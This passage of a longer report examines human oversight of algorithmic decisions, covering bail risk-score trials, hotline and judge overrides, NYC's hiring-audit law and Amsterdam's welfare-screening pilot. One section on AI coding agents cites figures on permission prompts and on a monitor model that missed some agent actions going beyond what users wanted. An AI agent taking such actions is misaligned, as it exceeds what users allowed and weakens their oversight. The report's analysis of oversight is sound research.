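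The county started to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), did not come out until that August, and the final report followed in January 2024. By then the county had no comparison group for checking whether the effect had changed.

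### The same score in Utah

A newer trial tested the PSA in four Utah counties, where the score had more opportunity to influence decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that judges there make the first decision from a file, without a hearing. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record they choose to look up. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests.

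The Utah judges were much stricter than the tool. They imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they could not see the PSA and in 46.1% when they could. Release without bail rose from about 18% of cases to 24%, a statistically significant increase. In Dane County, where the tool was stricter than the officials, the same score did not change the overall rate. The effect of a recommendation therefore depends on what the reviewer would have done without it, and a result from one court is a poor guide to results in another.

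More releases are not necessarily better decisions. Rearrest rates give a rough indication of whether the judges knew something that the tool did not. In the cases where they could not see the PSA, the shares of defendants arrested again within two years were:

| | Judge released the defendant | Judge imposed cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| PSA did not recommend release | 17.4% | 23.1% |

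In both rows, the people judges released were less likely to be arrested again than those who had to pay bail. This suggests that the judges' disagreements with the tool contained some useful information. But bail itself may prevent crimes while a defendant is in jail, or make later crimes more likely if he loses his job. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw figures cannot show how often judges were right.

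Imai and colleagues also argue that a judge needs to know how much bail would change a defendant's behavior, whereas a risk score predicts only what the defendant will do if released. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released. With bail, the chance falls to 10% for the first and stays at 30% for the second. They have the same risk score, but bail reduces the risk only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that take into account the likely outcomes both with and without bail. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be to consider both how likely an error is and whether withholding the payment would get it corrected.

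### When staff override a score

Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score that estimates the risk to a child to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores in some cases. The researchers could later calculate the scores that staff should have seen, so the fault provided the kind of test that is usually set up in a laboratory.

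Staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They corrected for only part of the fault. This is a better result than in the heart-sound experiment, perhaps because hotline staff also knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history. With only the score and a short summary, they would have had little basis for disagreeing.

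The study cannot show whether each override was right, because it compares decisions with a correctly calculated score, which can also be wrong about a child. The county could have detected the fault from a sudden rise in overrides, but a manager could also have mistaken the rise for disobedience.

Evidence on judges is less favourable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' overrides in bail cases with what the algorithm would have achieved. The comparison relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked,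 and to react less strongly to striking events.

This is consistent with the results from Dane County, because officials can make fewer errors than a strict tool by releasing more people and still be poor at choosing which recommendations to reject. The study does show that an average can obscure large differences between reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers each make 100 overrides, and nine of them get 50 right while the tenth gets 80 right. Overall, 53% of the overrides are right, and the organisation may forbid them. It would do better to check a sample of each reviewer's overrides, find out what information the tenth reviewer is using, and give it to the others or add it to the model.

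### Approval prompts for AI agents

In recent years, people have had to approve millions of small actions by AI agents, as well as these major decisions. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands on a computer. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. This is sign-off, as described earlier, but a single task can require dozens of approvals.

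*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure has the same weakness as the agreement rate in Dane County. If an agent asks permission for 100 actions and two of them would do harm, a user who refuses seven might have stopped both harmful actions or neither. A firm could test whether users catch harmful actions by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful user ought to refuse, and counting how many users approve it.

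Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users also have more reason to interrupt an agent that runs without asking, and people who had a bad experience may have given up the tool before they became experienced users. An interruption may also come too late to prevent harm, such as the deletion of a file.

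Companies have responded by asking less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can work freely, and reports that this cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Auto mode goes further and lets a second model decide which actions to block. In Anthropic's tests, this model mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A user who read every prompt carefully might do better, while one who approved everything would miss them all. The company's figures do not show where typical users fall between the two, so we cannot tell from them whether the second model makes Claude Code safer than its prompts did.

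### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents gradually erodes the skills people need to oversee them, which they see as a deeper problem than too many prompts. Their position paper, from August 2026, draws on other people's research and does not report a new experiment or measure approval rates.

The argument begins with the overseer's workload. Users of an agent pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe, and whether it is likely to have side effects. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than they can read them, so they look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.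 After many routine approvals, users stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same applies to agents. A programmer who no longer writes code becomes worse at spotting mistakes in it, and a beginner who starts with an agent may never learn how. They add that AI developers often use human feedback to train models. If tired users approve poor work, training on their approvals could teach each new model to produce more of it.

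The strongest field evidence for a loss of skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, during colonoscopies. After their clinics began using AI routinely, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods and did not assign clinics at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Detection usually improves while doctors are using AI. In one randomised trial, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. A clinic may therefore do better overall with AI but be less prepared for a software failure.

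It is less certain that this applies to agents, because much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite studies other kinds of automation or relies on short experiments or people's own reports. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is some evidence against the idea that oversight simply fades with use, although it does not measure whether those interruptions are right. A direct test would follow agent users and a similar group working without an agent for a year, regularly asking both groups to find planted mistakes without an agent's help.

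Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers add deliberate pauses at important steps and design screens that help users understand what the agent is doing. They also propose that employers train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate the people who do the checking, and make sure that they keep practising the underlying work. These measures take time, which most organisations buy agents to save. In the benefits office, practice might mean that each reviewer decides twenty complete files a month without the model. If the office already checks a random sample of applications in full, its reviewers could practise on those files with little extra work.

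## Audits and surveys of how organisations apply the checks

Trials measure how well a check works in organisations that have agreed to take part in research. Most other organisations publish neither their fairness results nor their reviewers' error rates, so outsiders rarely know whether they run the checks. Employers in New York City are a partial exception, because Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires them to publish the results of a fairness test on certain hiring software.

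### What the law requires of hiring tools

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has completed a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in New York City about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details.

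If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from the share of its applicants who move forward. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of sex and race or ethnicity. In the department's invented example, 215 of 412 white men move forward (52.2%) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%), so the impact ratio for Black men is 0.81. The ratio for Native American women is 0.79, but there are only 17 of them, and it would have been 0.90 if one more had moved forward. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary still gives the group's numbers and the reason for the omission. Native American women fall below that threshold in the example.

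The department's table contains a mistake. It lists a ratio of 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, but its separate figures for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 successes among 395 applicants, which would make the ratio 0.84.

Other tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the comparison can miss what matters. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the 200 with the highest scores:

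| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Get an interview | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |

The employer would publish the 1.00.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, explains that employers do not have to act on the audit's findings. An employer with a ratio of 0.40 can therefore keep using the tool under Local Law 144, although laws against discrimination still apply. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise disparate impact expressly. A rejected applicant might use a low published ratio as evidence in a disparate impact claim. An employer that expects a poor result therefore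 has a reason to repair or drop the tool, but also a reason to conclude that Local Law 144 does not cover the tool.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

Employers in New York City decide for themselves whether the city's law covers the software they use to assess applicants. Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's conclusions. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected to the proposed version of the rule because, with most of these products, humans still make the final decision after the software has sorted and scored the applicants.

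If a recruiter is told to give equal weight to the score, the CV and a phone call, the tool probably falls outside the law. The employer could then skip the fairness check because a recruiter also reviews applicants, even if she always follows the software's ranking and never phones anyone with a low score. An investigator could test whether recruiters defer to the score by comparing how often they phone applicants with similar CVs and different scores, but would need the employer's records.

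This discretion makes the public record hard to interpret. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the other employers may use no such software, and some may have decided that theirs is exempt. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is not subject to it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

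Of the 18 employers' reports, 13 were distinct, and 96% of the 386 impact ratios in them were above 0.80. This may be because hiring software usually treats groups similarly, or because employers with worse results used the same discretion to keep them private.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, a larger study of the audits themselves, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. They cite an industry report that over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software scores people.

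At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the 96% in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios. A complete audit of a selection tool has 23, of which three are 1.00 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.80, more than half of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios are for groups so small that they could be due to chance.

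Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for. The city does not allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the ratios could move. Suppose that a people in a group applied, s of them were successful, and x applicants have missing details. If all x belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

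```
lowest:   s / (a + x)          (none of the x were successful)
highest:  (s + x) / (a + x)    (all of the x were successful)
```

In the department's example, 170 of 390 Black applicants are successful, which gives a ratio of 0.84, and 250 applicants have missing details. If all 250 were Black, which the researchers accept is unlikely, the true ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. If the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 under the first assumption and 28% under the second.

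Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rule allows "test data" where an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. The department has set no standards for such data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough invented applicants the ratios would be close to 1.00 regardless of how the tool scored real applicants.

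Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but auditors can pool the records of many employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from different companies, and concluded that audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers probably drew on the same analyses. They often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. If that employer interviews the top tenth of applicants and the others interview half, the pooled ratio is a poor measure of its own hiring.

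The researchers also could not find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. They could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old one could no longer compare them.

Employers and software firms still used the audits as proof of fairness. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The researchers recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep all versions in one public place. This would stop reports from disappearing, but it would identify employers that have wrongly decided they are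 exempt only if those employers also had to file their reasons.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His report, 2024-N-6, came out in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes his finding that the enforcement was "ineffective".

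The department had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Because these violations were only potential and one company could account for several, the count does not show that 17 companies broke the law. In its review, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

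Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies it reviewed from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed employers with published audits. A review limited to such employers cannot detect those that should have published an audit but did not.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on an IT company's website, reports that the department received two complaints in two years. The state auditors also made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and nine never reached the department. In one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

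Misrouted calls explain only part of the shortage of complaints. Even if three quarters of complaints were misrouted, the two received would imply only about eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers. A more likely cause is that applicants don't know a tool has assessed them. The department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants who received no notice would have little way of learning. Employers that ignore the law entirely are therefore less likely to attract complaints than those that partly comply.

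Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it waited for complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, more technical help and closer reading of the audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers fear enforcement.

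WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that in September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. On 1 October the department and two other city agencies issued a joint policy statement that relying on an algorithm does not excuse a violation of the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). On 20 October the department proposed adding this principle to its consumer-protection rules.

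These steps could greatly improve enforcement of Local Law 144, because the new division could look for missing audits without waiting for complaints. But the department's largest settlement of the year concerned pay for DoorDash's delivery workers. A better test would be to repeat the review of the 32 companies, add a random sample of employers that have posted nothing, and ask each employer in that sample what software it uses and how.

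Not all other states have copied the audit requirement. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut's new law, effective from October 2027, requires employers to disclose their tools but not to audit them for bias, although a court may consider evidence of bias testing. Illinois bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect and requires notice to employees. Under either law, people learn that software was involved but do not receive even an incomplete impact ratio.

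### Policies that rely on human oversight

Local Law 144 makes employers measure something, however imperfectly, but policies on human review often require no measurement. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 of these policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials must be free to depart from its output, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that research gives little reason to expect that people can.

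He also argues that such policies can themselves cause harm. An agency criticised for using a flawed tool can reply that an official makes the final decision, which lets it adopt a tool it could not otherwise have defended. When the tool makes a mistake, the official who failed to catch it takes the blame, rather than the managers who chose the tool or the company that sold it. On this view, ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to justify the tool on its merits.

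Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. The invented benefits office could gather such evidence by mixing 40 files with wrong verdicts into its reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers caught 20, their true detection rate would probably be between 35% and 65%, and the office would have to argue publicly that this was good enough for decisions about people's rent.

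Some reviewers do better than Green's general claim suggests. Hotline staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had distorted, and a tenth of the judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. These results suggest that reviewers' performance varies between workplaces, so an agency still needs evidence about its own reviewers and cannot rely on research from elsewhere.

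Others question whether catching errors is the right measure of human review. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a human may also be there to treat the applicant with dignity or to answer for the result, and they want lawmakers to specify which purpose the human serves. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues list what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, an adequate understanding of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. An office could discover without an experiment that its reviewers do not meet these conditions, for instance because they cannot open the applicant's documents.

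Green's proposal could also delay tools that are better than current practice. Few agencies measure how often their caseworkers are wrong without software, and if that error rate is high, the delay harms applicants. An agency could check for this by testing its caseworkers on the same files as the tool.

### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys cover far more organisations than any audit, though in less depth. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have run these tests, so patients of poorer hospitals may be less protected.

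The closest figures on confidence gates come from a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, and classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous systems decide many cases alone but are designed to involve a human in critical or ambiguous ones, which this report calls deferral. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The figures do not cover where firms set their thresholds or whether the confidence scores were calibrated.

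The consulting firm McKinsey asked directly about review in a global survey published in March 2025. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees checked all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees checked a fifth or less. None of the three surveys measured how many errors reviewers caught.

A hospital that compared missed diagnoses between groups and then replaced its model would give the same answer about bias testing as one that made the comparison and did nothing with the result. Respondents may also not know what happens elsewhere in their organisation, or may prefer to give the answer that sounds responsible. The resulting error could be large. When two public bodies examined the New York postings of the same 32 companies, one found 17 times as many problems as the other. A company is unlikely to assess its own compliance more strictly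 than the department did.

Governments have the same difficulty with their own agencies. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit of New York City's AI governance highlighted the city's reliance on agencies to report which tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean that agencies have become more open or that they have bought more tools. Government Technology reports that an earlier audit of New York State's agencies found too little central guidance and oversight of systems used for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and looking for fraudulent driving licence applications.

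Research on systems in use provides limited evidence of how organisations apply the checks. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical ways to monitor, audit and document machine-learning systems, selected from 2,590 database records and two additional searches. Many of these studies propose a design or prototype, and fewer evaluate one in a realistic setting, over a long period or within an organisation's own decision process.

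Selecting the papers took a lot of judgement. Two of the researchers screened them, and at the full-text stage their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion, but another team might have kept a noticeably different set. The 44 studies are also a sample of publications, so they cannot show what share of organisations uses any of these methods.

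Nirujan and colleagues find that existing methods often detect or record a problem in one part of a system but rarely connect it to a person responsible for acting on it. In the benefits office, software might calculate and store the impact ratio correctly every month. If the ratio fell to 0.74 and no manager had the duty to respond, the office would record the failed test and keep withholding payments.

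## Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, responded to a worrying fairness result by stopping a pilot of software that screened welfare applications, because the city could not show that the software did not discriminate. The city had already given journalists its code and documents, and it also ran the journalists' tests on its own data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there have been comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. In Amsterdam, outsiders can follow a fairness test, a score threshold and human review from the first design to live use.

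### The design and the objections

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a doubtful one to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

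In 2019 the city began to design a model, Smart Check, to take over caseworkers' initial screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and have good grounds for a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent the debts people incur when they have to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. In one document, the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

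The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each fact about an applicant affects the score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further scrutiny.

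*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, describes how employees reviewed every flagged application. One enforcement employee checked whether the application warranted an investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions on automation bias. Applications without a flag went to ordinary caseworkers, who could still refer them to enforcement. This is triage in the sense used earlier, because the score determined how much scrutiny an application received.

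The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. The city first presented the model to the Participation Council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports a wider concern about the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other features but continued the project. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it.

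### The first model's figures

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The size of the disparity also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged among all applicants, but 70% more likely among those whose applications gave no grounds for investigation.

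The table contains enough information to work out the base rates. The wrongly flagged share and the false positive rate count the same people, but the first divides by the whole group and the second only by those who gave no grounds for investigation. Dividing one by the other gives the size of that second group:

```
non-Dutch:  17.68 / 43.88 = 40%, so the base rate is about 60%
Dutch:      13.70 / 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate is about 47%
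```

With base rates this far apart, the proof described earlier rules out equality on every measure unless the model makes no mistakes.

The city ran the journalists' tests on three datasets: the training and test data, a trial on recent applications known as the pre-pilot, and the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports does not specify which one the table describes. It is probably the training and test data, in which more than half of the cases warranted investigation, because the table's base rates are similar. In their ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because the table's 29% gap is close to the 30% that the city found in the pre-pilot.

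If so, the rates of 60% and 47% apply only to people the city had already chosen to investigate, and do not show that non-Dutch applicants in general made more mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and 100 in each have made a serious error. Caseworkers investigate 128 Dutch applicants and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and find 60 serious errors in each group. The records would then show a base rate of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, although both groups made serious errors at the same rate. A model trained on these records could treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk, because caseworkers had investigated more Dutch applicants who had made no serious error.

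This may have happened in Amsterdam. The city tested its caseworkers as well as its model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, while the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men more often. Alternatively, investigators may have been too ready to record a non-Dutch person's application as suspicious. The city admitted that the labels in its training data were open to subjective interpretation.

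### Choosing a measure and reweighting the data

The city chose to equalise the wrongly flagged share of each group because an investigation without good cause can be distressing, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was mainly about the efficiency of the model's predictions and took too little account of the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The wrongly flagged share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because an office has to recheck only the applications that the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need the right answer for the other applications.

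The measure can miss a gap in false positive rates when base rates differ widely. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share in the table to 13.70%, matching the Dutch share, the model would have passed. But only 40% of the non-Dutch group gave no grounds for investigation, so their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The problem is much smaller among all applicants. With base rates of 8% and 6%, for example, wrongly flagging 5% of each group would give false positive rates of 5.4% and 5.3%. The choice between the two measures therefore matters mainly in data made up of past investigations.

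The city tested the first model in the pre-pilot, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The developers then reweighted the training data, which means that they made some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contains 1,000 Western cases, of which 500 warranted investigation, and 1,000 non-Western cases, of which 600 did. The following weights would bring both groups to 55%:

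| | Warranted investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western nationality | 0.92 | 1.13 |

These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions. Nationality is not an input to the model, but reweighting makes features associated with nationality less useful for fitting the training data.

The method achieved its main purpose of making Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In an internal test, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth investigating. But men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) grew. This can happen when a model flags fewer non-Dutch applicants and more Dutch ones. It usually drops the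 most doubtful non-Dutch cases first, which makes the remaining flags more reliable, while the Dutch cases it adds are doubtful. Because flags on Dutch applicants were already less reliable, both changes widen the gap.

Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. The proof shows that the measures cannot all be equal, but a model with better information could still narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting could not be expected to do so, because it adds no information about applicants.

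Reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents. They were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference increased. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Accounts differ on the exact months.

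The model had passed the city's main fairness test on recorded applications, but it failed the same test within months of going live. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose. The share of flags that were well founded was almost the same as when caseworkers made the decisions.

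Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, or the reweighting may have corrected too far. Chance could also explain part of it, but the published percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many men and women the pilot covered and how many of each the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women (12.25%), a relative difference of about 22%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, the same relative difference would be much less likely to arise by chance.

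In Openresearch.amsterdam's more favourable account of the city's final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If investigations rose and the share with good grounds stayed about the same, the number of false positives must have risen too, unless the evaluation used a different definition or comparison.

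The accounts also differ on how the model compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both could be true if staff looked at every application but did not record their own decision on whether to flag it. In that case, the only benchmark is the caseworkers' earlier record, which covers different applicants.

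### What a score of 0.56 meant

A score of 0.56 looks like a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation. In the training data, that may have been roughly true. But more than half of those cases warranted investigation, and far fewer of the new applications did. The formula given earlier for a changed base rate shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the true base rates were 50% in the training data and 7% among new applications:

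```
odds at the threshold:   0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27
change in prior odds:    (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.075
corrected odds:          1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%
```

An application just above the threshold would have a 9% chance of deserving investigation. To flag only applications with an actual chance of 56% or more, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

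This calculation is an illustration, because 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, not the share who deserved it. Caseworkers were wrong about many of the people they flagged and presumably missed others, so the true base rate could be higher or lower. The formula also assumes that only the base rate changed, but the training cases were people somebody had already found suspicious, and they may have differed from ordinary applicants in many other ways.

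Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, because the pilot produced many more false positives relative to false negatives. The city could have detected this without a fairness test by comparing the share of recent applications that scored above 0.56 with the caseworkers' usual 7%.

### What outsiders could check

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and the city returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the organisation knows of. Other cities could copy it, but it depends on trust, because Amsterdam could have altered the totals. The journalists saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

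More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were substantially the same, but small differences between groups deserve little weight.

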